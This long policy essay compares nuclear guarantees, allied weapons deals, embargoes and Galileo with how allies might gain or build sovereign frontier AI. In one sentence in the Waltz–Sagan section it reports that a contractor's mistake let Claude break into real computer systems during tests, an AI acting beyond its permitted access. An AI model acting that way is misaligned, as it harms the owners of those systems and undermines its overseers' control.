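In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2013), Bleek and Lorber combined a statistical analysis of many countries with a study of South Korea and found that guarantees significantly reduce a country's tendency to seek nuclear weapons. In *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation* (2014), Reiter compared alliances, foreign troops and foreign nuclear weapons as ways of reassuring an ally. He found that troop deployments can help prevent proliferation, but he argues that a threatened state may refuse some kinds of help, such as nuclear weapons on its soil, for fear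 of being dragged into a war.

Other results are weaker. Lanoszka cites a study in which having a nuclear-armed protector made countries less likely to take a nuclear program further but hardly changed their chances of having a program. Another study found only a weak correlation between alliances and several measures of proliferation.

Studies disagree partly because only about thirty countries have ever considered nuclear weapons, so the results can depend on how researchers classify a few of them. Lanoszka complains that some datasets count Indonesia because of what its leaders said but omit West Germany, which actually joined a weapons project. West Germany was a treaty ally of the United States and hosted American troops and nuclear weapons, so leaving it out makes guarantees look more effective than they were.

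Countries with guarantees also differ from those without them in other ways, which creates a selection problem. The United States mostly protected states with dangerous enemies, which had the strongest reasons to want a bomb, so a simple comparison makes guarantees look less effective than they are. But a government determined to have its own weapons may avoid a close alliance, which can bias the comparison in the opposite direction.

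Selection can hide the effect of threats even more completely. Suppose ten governments want nuclear weapons, and eight of them depend heavily on American trade and protection. If those eight hold back for fear of sanctions and the other two go ahead despite the threat, the record will show two attempts at sanctions, both failures, even though the threat worked in eight cases out of ten.

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, finds that American sanctions did not stop nuclear weapons programs already under way but did deter dependent states from starting new ones. He uses data on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000 and a separate list of American sanctions, and argues that sanctions had this deterrent effect after the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that made them credible. According to Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries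 started programs between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple did so afterwards. Lanoszka lists three countries that first started a program after 1980 (Algeria, Romania and Syria), and none was an American ally.

Sanctions may be only part of the explanation. Many more countries had joined the NPT by then, and suppliers had tightened their rules on nuclear exports. Taiwan also continued its secret work after the new American penalties took effect, so Lanoszka thinks good intelligence did more than sanctions to stop it. But the two depend on each other, because Washington can't punish a program it hasn't found.

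A supplier can also help create the weapons programs it later tries to stop. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. It found that countries that received civilian help were more likely to start weapons programs and to succeed, especially if they faced security threats. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) found that countries were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons if they had received "sensitive assistance", meaning bomb designs, weapons-grade material or plants for making it.

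Selection is a problem here too, since a government that secretly wants a bomb has a reason to buy reactors. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* takes a more hopeful view of civilian help, arguing that a country with nuclear power stations has more of the skills needed to build a bomb but also attracts more scrutiny and has more to lose from sanctions. The Kori 2 reactor is an example, because South Korea's wish for nuclear power gave Washington leverage.

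Case studies have their own selection problem. Gerzhoy and Lanoszka concentrate on allies that took a serious interest in nuclear weapons, and an ally that never considered building a bomb leaves few documents explaining why. The cases are therefore better evidence of how hard it is to stop a program than of how often reassurance prevents one.

### Waltz, Sagan and the number of nuclear states

All these studies treat the spread of nuclear weapons as something to prevent, but the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1981 that a gradual spread would make the world safer. He later debated the point with Scott Sagan in their book *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). Their disagreement closely resembles the one about whether more AI developers would be dangerous.

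Waltz reasoned that nobody can be confident of winning a war against a nuclear state. An attacker would have to destroy all of the state's weapons, and even a small chance that a few would survive should deter an attack. A weak country therefore needs only a small, well-hidden arsenal to be safe from conquest. Waltz also expected new nuclear states to look after their weapons carefully, because they would have few and would suffer terribly from a mistake.

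Sagan replied that military organisations, not perfectly rational states, look after nuclear weapons. These organisations follow routines, hide their failures and sometimes put their own interests above their country's. He had collected accounts of many near-accidents in the American program, which was richer and more experienced than any newcomer's would be. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at an intruder climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. At another base, in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

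The historical record doesn't settle the argument. India and Pakistan fought a war in Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. Sagan thought the weapons had made Pakistani officers bold enough to start it, while Waltz thought they had kept it small. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 doesn't prove Waltz right either. Even if the chance of one had been 1 percent every year, the world would have had about a 45 percent chance of avoiding one for eighty years.

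The question matters again because many of the states now most likely to seek nuclear weapons are American allies (Dalton 2026). Politicians or commentators have raised the possibility in Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea, among others. CSIS's *Friendly Proliferation* notes that South Korea's president spoke in 2023 about his country's ability to build nuclear weapons. FAS's *Don't Let American Allies Go Nuclear* largely agrees with Sagan. It warns that allied governments can collapse, thieves can steal materials or know-how, and an ally might use its weapons in a crisis.

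Sagan's argument applies to AI more readily than Waltz's. The contractor's mistake that let Claude break into real computer systems during tests is the kind of organisational failure Sagan had in mind, and more developers mean more chances for such failures. Waltz's case depends on fear of retaliation, but one country's model would not prevent an accident in another or deter a criminal with a stolen copy. His reasoning is more useful on the danger that one country will dominate the others, since a state with strong AI of its own would be harder to coerce.

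### Where the comparison with AI fails

Lanoszka's main conclusion is that a protector can discourage an ally from starting a nuclear program more easily than it can stop one. It is too late to discourage ordinary sovereign AI programs, because dozens of countries already have them. But no middle power has yet started a project on the scale of Leicht's $500 billion plan, so reassurance could still discourage one. West Germany's example suggests that many allies would stop short of a frontier project but keep the skills and equipment to begin one later.

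This lesson applies to AI only with large qualifications, because AI has far more civilian uses than nuclear technology. West Germany could give up nuclear weapons and keep its power stations, because a reactor is different from a weapon and inspectors can monitor the steps between them. The civilian and military uses of a general-purpose AI model cannot be separated this way, since the same skills may be used to repair a company's software or to attack it. An ally that gave up advanced AI would therefore lose much more than military power, and a promise of protection would be a poor substitute. It would need access to the models themselves. One advantage is that the ally would use this access every day and notice at once if it failed, whereas nobody could fully test a nuclear guarantee without a war.

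Private companies also build most frontier AI. In the 1970s Washington could obstruct South Korea's program by talking to the few governments that controlled nuclear exports. A developer like Mistral can raise money from investors and hire researchers without waiting for a government decision. Nvidia's dominance in chips gives Washington some of the leverage it had over reactors, but chips keep working for years after delivery, whereas South Korea's reactors needed fresh fuel. Most of the enriched uranium on the market came from the United States.

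Software is also far easier to reproduce than plutonium. Carter's officials could ask Taiwan to hand over the material it had made, and Taiwan would then have needed years to replace it. A government that agreed to end an AI program could delete the model's weights in front of witnesses and still have a copy on a drive elsewhere. If it had already published the weights, other people could keep using their copies even if the government honored the agreement.

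Finally, governments have no agreed way to verify restraint in AI. International nuclear inspectors count fuel, install cameras and take samples, but they can still miss things, such as South Korea's experiments of the early 1980s, which came to light only in 2004. For AI, no treaty defines a forbidden model, and no inspectorate can check what a data centre is training. Outsiders would probably notice the data centres for a project as large as Leicht's, but would have much more trouble finding a secret program that used only as many chips as Mistral did for Large 4.

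## What do disputes over jointly developed weapons show about bargaining for access?

A deal on access to AI would resemble an arms deal more than a nuclear guarantee, because the ally would get to use the technology. Allies have bought American missiles and helped develop American jets, and for more than sixty years they have argued with Washington about how much of that technology to share. Those disputes give some idea of what an ally can win by bargaining and when it builds its own weapons instead.

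### Skybolt

In 1960 Britain cancelled its Blue Streak missile after spending about £60 million on it, and arranged to buy Skybolt, an American ballistic missile that bombers could launch from a distance. British officials hoped to get it "without strings", according to The National Archives' *British defence policy 1960*. Under the terms in History in Pieces' *Skybolt Agreement* (2014), Britain would order about 100 missiles, fit its own warheads and face no special conditions on their use. But the United States promised delivery only if development succeeded. In return, President Eisenhower wanted a base for American submarines at Holy Loch in Scotland.

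By December 1962 Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, wanted to cancel the Skybolt missile because it was late, expensive and unreliable. The Spectator (1962) called Skybolt a necessity for Britain's nuclear force but only a convenience for the United States, which had other missiles. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1962), President Kennedy admitted he had not realised how the British would react.

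The American offers improved within days. The White House's *Last conversation with the President before NATO meeting of December 1962* (1962) records a plan to let Britain pay Skybolt's remaining development costs. When Kennedy met Prime Minister Macmillan at Nassau, he offered to split those costs, at about $100 million each. Macmillan declined because McNamara had already disparaged the missile in public. He also rejected another missile, Hound Dog, which would have left British bombers with eighteen inches of clearance at take-off. He wanted Polaris, the missile that American submarines carried.

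Macmillan said that Britain could build its own missile submarines in about six years, though doing so would require higher taxes and cause a deep rift. He gave up his most immediate means of pressure by promising to do nothing petty and saying the Americans could stay at Holy Loch. The next day, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he warned of an "agonizing reappraisal" of British policy if they failed to agree.

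Kennedy agreed to sell Polaris. Under the American Presidency Project's *Joint Statement Following Discussions With Prime Minister Macmillan*, Britain would build the submarines and warheads and assign them to NATO, except when it decided that "supreme national interests" were at stake. According to Thompson's *Memorandum for the Files*, Kennedy explained to the Soviet leader that a refusal would probably have led Britain to build a missile outside NATO's control, perhaps with France, and that West Germany might have followed. Kennedy had a reason to make the sale sound harmless to Moscow, and at Nassau he had worried that it would encourage other countries to ask for the same. Still, his explanation is good evidence that the threat of a separate British missile had some influence on his decision.

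Macmillan told Kennedy that giving up the British missile had been a mistake, but Britain never built a replacement. British officials still had doubts about American reliability in the 1970s and 1980s, according to the National Security Archive (2021), yet Britain replaced Polaris with another American missile, Trident.

### FS-X

Japan began with a better alternative, which was to develop its own fighter. In 1985 its military research institute announced that it could develop an advanced one, except for the engine, for about $1 billion. Washington wanted Japan to buy an American jet. In November 1988 the two governments compromised on the FS-X, a heavily modified version of the American F-16. Japan would pay for everything and lead the program, and American companies would get 40 percent of the development work.

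The $1 billion figure was probably far too low. GAO's *U.S.-Japan Cooperative Development* (1995) reports that the development estimate for even the modified F-16 was 280 billion yen by 1992, or about $2.5 billion at the exchange rate the governments later used. But the $1 billion claim was plausible enough to turn a sale into a joint program.

Congress then objected that Japan would use American technology to build up a rival aerospace industry. President Bush ordered a review in February 1989, and Japan agreed to guarantee American companies about 40 percent of production as well, protect American technology more tightly, and confirm American access to Japanese technology. When the companies' contract talks stalled that August, the US Air Force stopped sending technical data. The governments settled the dispute in February 1990.

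The United States eventually released more than 90 percent of the F-16 documents, some in modified form, but withheld the flight control software, which keeps an unstable aircraft in the air and was also useful for civilian planes. Japan could have the software only if an American company developed it in the United States with little Japanese involvement, so Japan decided to write its own. In 1993 the US Air Force offered to test this software on its own aircraft, and Japanese officials reportedly said they did not need the help. American officials knew little about its progress, although they considered it the main technical risk to the first flight.

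The aircraft, which the governments renamed the F-2, flew in 1995. By then Washington had agreed to classify the flight software as Japanese technology, giving up its right to receive the software automatically and free of charge. GAO's *U.S.-Japan Fighter Aircraft* (1997) put the program's total cost at about $14 billion for a planned 130 aircraft, much more than F-16s would have cost. Japan learned a lot about making complex aircraft systems work together, though less than it would have by working alone. Washington still withheld the most advanced engine technology.

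### How Washington controls an F-35 it has sold

The F-35 is a stealth fighter that the United States developed with money from eight partner countries. A foreign owner's pilots can take off without American permission, but the owner depends on the United States in four ways.

The first is source code, the human-readable form of the software. Without it, an air force cannot change the jet's software to add a weapon or fix a fault. Defense Industry Daily's *F-35 JSF Program* (2009) reports that an American official told Reuters in November 2009 that no partner would get the code. The United States planned to make changes and distribute upgrades from its own facility.

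The F-35 needs mission data to recognise enemy radars and plot a route that avoids them. TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* explains that foreign customers pay the full cost of a centre in the United States that prepares and tests these files for them. American policy bars them from running independent tests anywhere else. A jet with old files can still fly, but its pilot is more likely to be detected and shot down.

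Spare parts pass through a supply network that American companies largely control. Many electronic units are sealed, and only designated facilities may open them for repair. An owner that lost access could keep some jets flying for a while by stripping parts from others.

The last is upgrades. Fortune's *Trump's trade war could claim a new victim* (2025) cites an expert who said that delaying them could make a jet, or even a whole fleet, inoperable.

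TWZ reports that Israel is the only operator with a deal to run its jets outside the American logistics network, install its own software and do its own major maintenance. Israel still needs spare parts from abroad.

### The "kill switch" scare

In March 2025, after the Trump administration suspended military aid and intelligence for Ukraine, newspapers across Europe asked whether the United States could switch off their countries' F-35s. Belgium's defence chief said he had no indication that it could, and the Swiss defence ministry said that nobody could block the jets remotely. The Pentagon's F-35 office said on 18 March that "there is no kill switch". Breaking Defense (2025) noted that two allies had just said they were reconsidering which fighters to buy.

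No evidence of a hidden switch has emerged. But the denials did not address allies' broader concern, because the United States can also disable a fleet more slowly by withdrawing support. The Swiss ministry also conceded that full independence would require developing every system and component at home, which it called unrealistic.

Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist at the British think tank RUSI, accepted that the dependence was real but thought many allies had a bigger problem. An independent jet would not let them fight alone if they also rely on the United States for targeting, long-range communications and munitions. Bronk estimated that Britain would need a decade and vast investment to build a credible force without the F-35. That may be why the scare did not lead to mass cancellations of Lockheed Martin's orders. In June 2025 the company had 13 European customers, and Jennings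 (2025), in *Paris Air Show 2025*, expected about 700 F-35s in Europe by the early 2030s, including American ones.

### Britain's promise and Turkey's expulsion

Britain had raised the same fear nineteen years earlier. In March 2006 its procurement minister, Lord Drayson, threatened to cancel a £12 billion order unless Britain got the source code, because the Americans could otherwise switch off the jets without warning (quoted in Webster (2006), *Britain Warns US Over Jet Software Codes*). Officials began looking at alternatives. In December a parliamentary committee urged the government to focus on a "Plan B" aircraft if it did not have American assurances by the end of the year. According to FlightGlobal, Britain had already spent £560 million on the program and was planning two aircraft carriers for the jets.

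President Bush and Tony Blair had meanwhile promised that Britain would keep "operational sovereignty" over its aircraft, meaning that it could operate, upgrade and maintain them. FlightGlobal's *UK offered operational sovereignty* reported that they left the details for later. Drayson signed up to the next phase that December, saying in *Lord Drayson signs joint strike fighter deal* (2006) that he had received the assurances he needed. Three years later Washington said that Britain would not get the source code and also turned down its request for its own laboratory to reprogram mission data, but Britain stayed in the program.

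Turkey was one of the eight partners in the F-35 program and planned to buy 100 jets. It also bought the S-400, a Russian air defence system. American officials feared that the S-400 would collect data on how to detect the F-35 and that the data would reach Moscow. In July 2019, after Russia made its first deliveries, the United States expelled Turkey from the program, and Turkey did not receive even the jets it had paid for.

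Turkish companies made more than 900 parts for the F-35, but Turkey still lost its place in the program. The Pentagon expected to spend $500–600 million on moving the work elsewhere, according to Courthouse News, while Turkey lost more than $9 billion in expected orders (DefenceTalk). Daily Sabah's *Turkey's departure from F-35 program could worsen supply chain issues* reports that the Pentagon planned to keep buying parts from Turkish companies until about 2022 to avoid delays. Turkey, which already had a successful drone industry, continued developing its own stealth fighter, Kaan, which first flew in 2024.

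### KF-21

In September 2014 South Korea agreed to buy 40 F-35s for 7.3 trillion won, about $6.4 billion. It expected the deal to help it develop its own fighter, then known as KF-X and now as the KF-21. According to Defense News' *Tech transfer hobbles South Korea's fighter program* (2015), Lockheed Martin offered 21 technologies as part of the deal and agreed to ask Washington about four more: an advanced radar, an infrared sensor, a targeting device and a radio jammer.

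Washington refused to transfer the four technologies to South Korea in April 2015. South Korea's defence minister went to the Pentagon that October and offered to guarantee that no third country would get them, but Washington still refused (Watching America's *Do You Still Have More To Say*). He got only a joint working group. In November, Washington also demanded separate negotiations over each of the other 21 technologies, according to Donga Ilbo's *Does President Park Know the Intent Behind US Refusal of Technology Transfer* (2015).

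The South Korean government said it could develop the four technologies itself. Jun (2015), in *F-35 technologies crucial for future air warfare*, thought the refusal had put the program in jeopardy. But South Korean companies did develop them, with some help from European and Israeli firms, and the KF-21 first flew in July 2022. Its engine is still American, which gives the US government a say over exports.

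### What gives an ally leverage

In this kind of bargaining, it seems plausible that an ally with a credible alternative gets better terms, that an ally that has already committed gets worse ones, and that refusing access can create a competitor. The table shows whether each generalisation fits the four disputes, with Britain and Turkey listed separately for the F-35.

| Dispute | Did an alternative improve the terms? | Did earlier commitments weaken the ally? | Did the ally build its own? |
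|---|---|---|---|
| Skybolt | Yes, it got Polaris | Yes, it had cancelled Blue Streak | No, it bought American missiles |
| FS-X | Yes, joint development replaced a purchase | Partly, since Washington reopened a signed deal | Yes, the flight software |
| F-35, Britain | Only on paper | Yes | Not yet; it is developing a fighter with Japan and Italy |
| F-35, Turkey | No, its Russian purchase led to its expulsion | Yes | It continued a fighter it had already started |
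| KF-21 | No | Yes, it had already ordered F-35s | Yes, all four technologies |

An alternative helped the buyer when the supplier disliked it and could prevent it by making a better offer. Kennedy did not want a separate British missile, and Reagan's officials did not want a purely Japanese fighter. The quality of the alternative mattered less. Macmillan's missile would have taken six years, and Japan's fighter was probably much more expensive than advertised. Turkey's alternative, a Russian system, failed as leverage because Washington objected to the system itself. A government that threatens to buy Chinese AI could make the same mistake if American officials decide that its networks are no longer safe for American models.

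South Korea's failure is harder to explain. European companies were obvious alternative suppliers, and The Diplomat's *Watch Out, F-35* (2015) asked whether they would profit from the refusal. The simplest explanation is that South Korea had already ordered its F-35s, so the United States had little to lose by refusing. But holding back the order might not have worked, since the United States denied the F-35's source code even to Britain, one of its closest allies.

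Commitments usually weakened the ally, though not really because of the money it had spent. Macmillan was in a weaker position because Britain no longer had a missile under development, and the £60 million spent on Blue Streak was gone whatever he did. Japan was a partial exception because it kept control of the FS-X's design and budget. The American companies also wanted their 40 percent share of the work, which gave Washington a reason not to let the program collapse.

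None of these refusals led a government to start a major program from nothing. Japan and South Korea already wanted their own fighters, and Turkey had begun work on Kaan before its expulsion. The refusals mostly changed which parts these countries learned to make themselves. Not all of the countries became commercial rivals, because Japan's ban on arms exports kept the F-2 out of foreign markets.

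### Did the supplier's rules last?

Partners in joint programs had to follow American rules, but only for the parts that Washington agreed to share. The US Air Force reviewed each F-16 document before Japan could have it. F-35 customers still have to test mission data in the United States and send sealed units to approved workshops. But when Washington withheld the FS-X's flight software, it also lost the chance to supervise the Japanese version. No accident followed, but American officials had wanted to check the Japanese software because it was essential to safety.

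Some rules also depended on the partner continuing to benefit. The Press (1962) reported in December that if Britain lost Skybolt, it might no longer feel bound by its promise not to give nuclear information to other countries. Kennedy then offered Polaris, so this was never tested. Expelling Turkey from the F-35 program protected the aircraft's secrets but didn't get rid of the Russian S-400s, which Turkey kept for years afterward. South Korea had offered to accept limits on passing on the four technologies. After Washington refused to share them, South Korea developed its own versions, and Washington lost the limits it could have had on the American ones.

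The same could happen with AI. If Washington refuses an ally a frontier model, it can't use the terms of access to influence how the ally tests and secures the model it builds instead. Washington could still offer help with safety testing, as the US Air Force did with the flight software. But Japan's reply suggests that a government whose request has just been refused may not want American testers looking at its work.

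### Why bargaining over a hosted model is harder

Washington never switched off a working weapon in any of these disputes. Skybolt was years from entering service, the KF-21 did not yet exist, and Turkey's F-35s had not joined its air force, so the ally had time to negotiate. Britain still had its bombers while Macmillan argued at Nassau. An F-35 fleet that lost American support would also deteriorate over time rather than stop flying at once.

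There is no such delay with an AI model that runs on an American company's servers. Fable's users lost access at once in June and had no copy to keep running. A government would then have to bargain while its ministries were already losing work, so it would be more likely to accept bad terms. This is another reason to keep a substitute ready. A copy of an American model on guarded servers in the ally's country would be more like an F-35, since without updates it would keep working but gradually fall behind.

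The timing of negotiations also matters. Britain and South Korea had the most bargaining power before they committed themselves, and a government has the most with an AI company before it builds its public services around that company's model. Britain's experience suggests asking for specific rights at that stage, because "operational sovereignty" turned out not to include the source code. Parts of the FS-X's nine supplementary agreements contradicted one another, and American officials who worked on the project recommended fewer agreements and clearer definitions for the production phase. AI access contracts will need to be equally precise about who may suspend a model and on what grounds.

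Leicht proposes that allies threaten to withhold supplies for American chipmaking, but only a few of them seem to have more leverage than Turkey had. The Pentagon found new sources for 1,005 Turkish parts and by 2020 was worried about only 15 of them, according to TRT World. The Dutch company ASML would be far harder to replace, because no other company sells the machines that print the most advanced chips. But those machines contain American components, so the United States could retaliate by cutting off ASML's supply of them. The Netherlands could use the threat to get a promise of access, as Macmillan used his, but carrying it out would badly hurt both countries.

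## What happened when states that had been cut off built their own weapons and satellites?

An ally whose bargaining fails can try to do without its supplier. After embargoes, Israel, South Africa and Turkey expanded their arms industries so that they would depend less on foreign suppliers. None became fully self-sufficient, but all three became exporters, sometimes selling to buyers that the embargoing countries would have turned away.

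### Three embargoes

France was Israel's main arms supplier until June 1967, when President Charles de Gaulle imposed an embargo as Israel went to war with its Arab neighbours. France held back 50 Mirage fighters and later five missile boats that Israel had already paid for, though Israeli crews secretly sailed the boats out of Cherbourg. In 1969 Britain backed out of a nearly completed tank deal, and the United States refused to sell Israel its modern M-60 tank. *Israel's Defense Industry* (1991), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes how Israel responded by building its own fighter (the Kfir), missile boats and tank (the Merkava).

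Israel had a head start because its factories were already making French jet trainers under licence and developing missiles. Even so, its spending on research and development rose by 300 percent between 1967 and 1972, and the number of defence workers almost doubled. By 1985 the defence industry employed 62,600 people and sold about $3.4 billion a year. But Israel's tanks and jets still used foreign engines, mostly American ones, some of which it made under licence.

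A voluntary arms embargo on South Africa began in 1963, and the UN Security Council made it mandatory in November 1977, after the anti-apartheid leader Steve Biko died in custody. Armscor, a state corporation, developed weapons for the armed forces. By 1983, when the CIA estimated its assets at $1.2 billion, Armscor could meet most of the forces' needs, but it still used front companies and false certificates to smuggle in high technology it could not make.

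Armscor's best-known product was the G5, a long-range gun. South African troops in Angola had found that Soviet-made artillery outranged theirs. Armscor got the design through a company run by the Canadian engineer Gerald Bull. The company tested two guns in Canada and on Antigua, and South Africa then took them home as production models. By 1989, according to FAS, the country could supply nearly everything its forces needed.

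The American arms embargo on Turkey was shorter, lasting from February 1975 to 1978. Congress imposed it after Turkey used American weapons to invade Cyprus in July 1974. During the invasion, Turkish jets sank one of their own navy's destroyers, partly because of poor communications. In 1975 a military foundation set up a company, Aselsan, to make radios. From 1985 a government fund with its own tax revenue paid for larger projects, including the assembly of American F-16 fighters.

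Turkey's most famous export, the Bayraktar TB2 armed drone, first flew in 2014, so the embargo can explain little of its development. A later refusal probably mattered more, when Congress opposed selling Turkey the armed American drones it wanted for its fight against Kurdish militants. The early TB2 still used an Austrian engine and a Canadian camera.

### Why a small country has to export

A weapon costs about the same to develop whether a country builds a hundred or several thousand. In the 1980s Israel planned to build 300 Lavi fighters, and FAS cites an estimate of $3 billion for their development, or $10 million per aircraft on top of roughly $17 million for production. If Israel had built 3,000, development would have added only $1 million to each. The United States can buy fighters in such numbers for its own forces, but a small country can get a similar saving only by selling abroad.

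Exports also keep factories busy when orders at home fall. After 1983 Israel cut its defence spending at home from about $3.2 billion a year to $2.6 billion. Yitzhak Rabin, the defence minister, told the industry that "only those who would export would survive". Exports rose from about $1.6 billion in 1985, or 47 percent of sales, to about $1.9 billion in 1989, or 59 percent. South Africa started an export drive in 1982 to get economies of scale, according to Human Rights Watch. A politician from its ruling party later said that "if you have the capability of manufacturing them, you will export them".

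Turkey's arms makers have a much larger army at home to sell to, but the country's exports have grown fastest of all. They rose from $2.28 billion in 2020 (Anadolu Agency, *Türk savunma ve havacılık sanayisi ihracat başarısını kalıcılaştırdı*) to $11.85 billion in the twelve months to November 2026 (Anadolu Agency, *Savunma ve havacılık ihracatı 11 ayda 9,3 milyar dolara ulaştı*). These official figures include civil aerospace. The home market still matters, since five Turkish companies alone earned $14.5 billion from arms in 2025 (Al-Monitor, *Turkey's arms revenues hit record $14.5B as growth tops Israel, UAE*, 2026), while the whole country's exports that year were about $10 billion.

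A government that relies on arms exports has a reason to be lenient about who buys. South Africa's Armscor both promoted and controlled the country's arms sales, which Human Rights Watch calls a blatant conflict of interest. Israel signed a record $19.2 billion of export contracts in 2025, and *All-Time Defense Export Record* (Israel Ministry of Defense, 2026) credits this partly to easier licensing. The ministry's director general said the budget for building up Israel's own forces now "relies heavily on these partnerships". The ministry also tightened its oversight, but it did so to protect military secrets.

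### The Lavi

Exports could not save Israel's most ambitious project, the Lavi fighter. Israel decided to develop it in 1979 as a fairly simple aircraft, but it grew into a rival to the F-16. According to GAO's *Analysis of Cost Estimates for Israel's Lavi Aircraft* (1987), the United States paid $1.33 billion of the $1.46 billion that Israel budgeted for the Lavi between 1980 and 1986. American companies also supplied the wings, tail, engine and flight control computer.

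Israel expected each Lavi aircraft to cost $14.5 million to produce, while the Pentagon expected $22.1 million. After GAO corrected both estimates, they were about $17.4 million and $17.8 million. Israel could not afford even the lower figure, because it had set a limit of $550 million a year and GAO projected annual spending of more than $1 billion by 1990, over half of all American military aid to Israel. Israeli officials told GAO that they hoped Washington would pay more. The Pentagon saw little chance of export income, because Arab and European countries were unlikely to buy the Lavi and any sale would need American permission.

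Israel's air force opposed the Lavi fighter because it could buy proven American jets for less. In July 1987 the Jerusalem Post reported that Washington had offered Rabin 120 F-16s and other incentives to stop the project, according to Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987). The cabinet cancelled the Lavi on 30 August by 12 votes to 11.

When Israel cancelled its Lavi fighter, its engineers became available to South Africa, another embargoed country. CIA's *The Impact of Cancelling the Lavi on Israel's Aircraft Industry* (1987) estimated that up to 3,000 people could lose their jobs, and noted that as many as 500 Lavi engineers had approached a South African company that was modernising Mirage fighters. The CIA doubted that the company could employ them all but expected some to go.

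Israel later sought self-sufficiency only in weapons it could not get abroad, according to the missile-defence expert Uzi Rubin. It concentrated on missiles, drones, electronics and upgrades for older equipment, and kept buying American fighters. This narrower policy has been far more successful commercially, but it has not made Israel independent of foreign suppliers. In 2021–25 the United States supplied 68 percent of Israel's imports of major arms and Germany 31 percent. A researcher quoted in Globes' *Israel overtakes UK in defense export rankings* (2026) says the Israeli military still "depends on imports for several key components".

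### Who decides where the weapons go?

A foreign part can give its supplier a veto over exports. The American engine in Israel's Kfir fighter gave the United States a say in every sale, and in 1977 the Carter administration blocked a sale to Ecuador on that basis. In 1989 France, whose embargo had led Israel to build the Kfir, agreed to sell Israel five engines to replace the American ones, so that Israel could offer the plane without American restrictions.

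Turkey's arms exports became harder to block as its weapons relied less on foreign parts. It agreed to sell Pakistan 30 attack helicopters in 2018, but the United States refused to license their engine for export and the deal collapsed. The TB2 drone had no comparable American part. Canada cancelled its export permits for the drone's camera in 2021, after finding that Azerbaijan had used it in a war with Armenia, and Turkey switched to a camera made by the Turkish company Aselsan. Later that year American officials complained about Turkish drone sales to Ethiopia, which was fighting rebels in Tigray, but they could not block them by refusing an engine licence. In January 2022 a drone strike on a camp for displaced people in Tigray killed more than fifty, and aid workers identified fragments of a Turkish-made bomb.

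South Africa was the least selective of the three about whom it sold to. Iraq bought about 100 South African G5 guns during its war with Iran. A middleman told the Mail & Guardian that he had introduced Iraqi officials to the gun on trips to Baghdad, and that the sales were to go through a front company to avoid the UN embargo. Iraq still had G5s when it fought an American-led coalition in 1991. Human Rights Watch lists governments or rebels in Angola, Haiti, Liberia, Nigeria, Rwanda, Somalia and Sudan among those that South Africa considered acceptable customers at some point.

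George, Djokic and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025*, give the three countries' recent shares of world exports of major arms.

| Country | Share in 2016–20 | Share in 2021–25 | Largest buyers in 2021–25 (share of the country's exports) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 3.1% | 4.4% | India (29%), Germany (21%), United States (7.8%) |
| Turkey | 0.9% | 1.8% | Pakistan (16%), UAE (12%), Ukraine (8.4%) |
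| South Africa | 0.4% | 0.4% | UAE (39%), Singapore (19%), Democratic Republic of the Congo (9.1%) |

Many of these sales did not worry the US government. The United States buys Israeli weapons, and Ukraine used TB2s against Russia's invasion in 2022. Some of the worrying buyers would have found another seller anyway. Turkey is one of five known suppliers of drones, armoured vehicles and transport aircraft to the army in Sudan's civil war, alongside Belarus, Iran, Kyrgyzstan and the UAE.

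A supplier can also influence a country's arms exports when the weapon contains none of the supplier's parts. In July 2000 Israel cancelled the sale of an early-warning aircraft to China under American pressure, although the radar was Israeli and the aircraft Russian. Israel needed American aid and fighter jets too much to refuse. South Africa had much less to lose because the West had already stopped selling it arms. A supplier that cuts a country off completely therefore loses more influence over that country's later exports than one that cuts it off partially.

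South Africa's arms industry shrank once the country's isolation ended. By 1994 its workforce had fallen from 160,000 to 50,000, and its exports were worth about $225 million. That July it made its first artillery sale since the UN lifted the embargo, a $120 million contract with Oman (Laufer, 1994, *Denel Sells Oman Arms Worth 120m*). But the new democratic government moved money away from the military, and Matthews and Koh also blame corruption and mismanagement for the industry's stagnation since then.

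### South Africa's nuclear devices

South Africa built six nuclear devices and started a seventh. Its scientists began studying nuclear explosives in the early 1970s, so the 1977 embargo did not start the program, though growing isolation strengthened the case for it. The devices had a simple design that fired one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. By official accounts, they cost well under 1 billion rand. The government planned to reveal them to Western powers in a crisis to make those powers intervene on its side.

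President F. W. de Klerk, who took office in 1989, had the devices dismantled. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending, and the bombs were an obstacle to better relations with other countries. He may also have wanted to keep them from a future government led by the African National Congress. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, and de Klerk revealed the program in March 1993. Officials had destroyed many documents by then, but international inspectors compared the uranium with the production records and found no sign that South Africa had hidden a device.

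South Africa's nuclear bombs were easier to give up than its guns because only a few hundred people worked on them at a time and no factory depended on exporting them. The country also had a new reason to trust its neighbours and the prospect of normal trade. A promise of restored supplies alone might not have persuaded it to give up the bombs.

### Galileo

European governments planned their own satellite navigation system, Galileo, because they feared that Washington might restrict GPS in a crisis. The American military runs GPS, and until May 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. Jacques Chirac, then the French president, warned that without Galileo Europe would risk becoming a vassal of the United States.

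Washington objected, and in December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, wrote to NATO defence ministers with his concerns. Europe was considering putting Galileo's encrypted government signal on the same frequencies as a new American military signal. If American forces jammed an enemy's use of Galileo in a war, they would also jam their own signal. European governments approved funding for Galileo anyway in March 2002.

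The United States and the European Union reached an agreement on GPS and Galileo in June 2004. Europe changed Galileo's government signal so that either system could be jammed locally without disabling the other's military service. The two sides also chose a common design for their open civilian signals, which made it easier to build receivers that use both. Each side kept full control of its own satellites.

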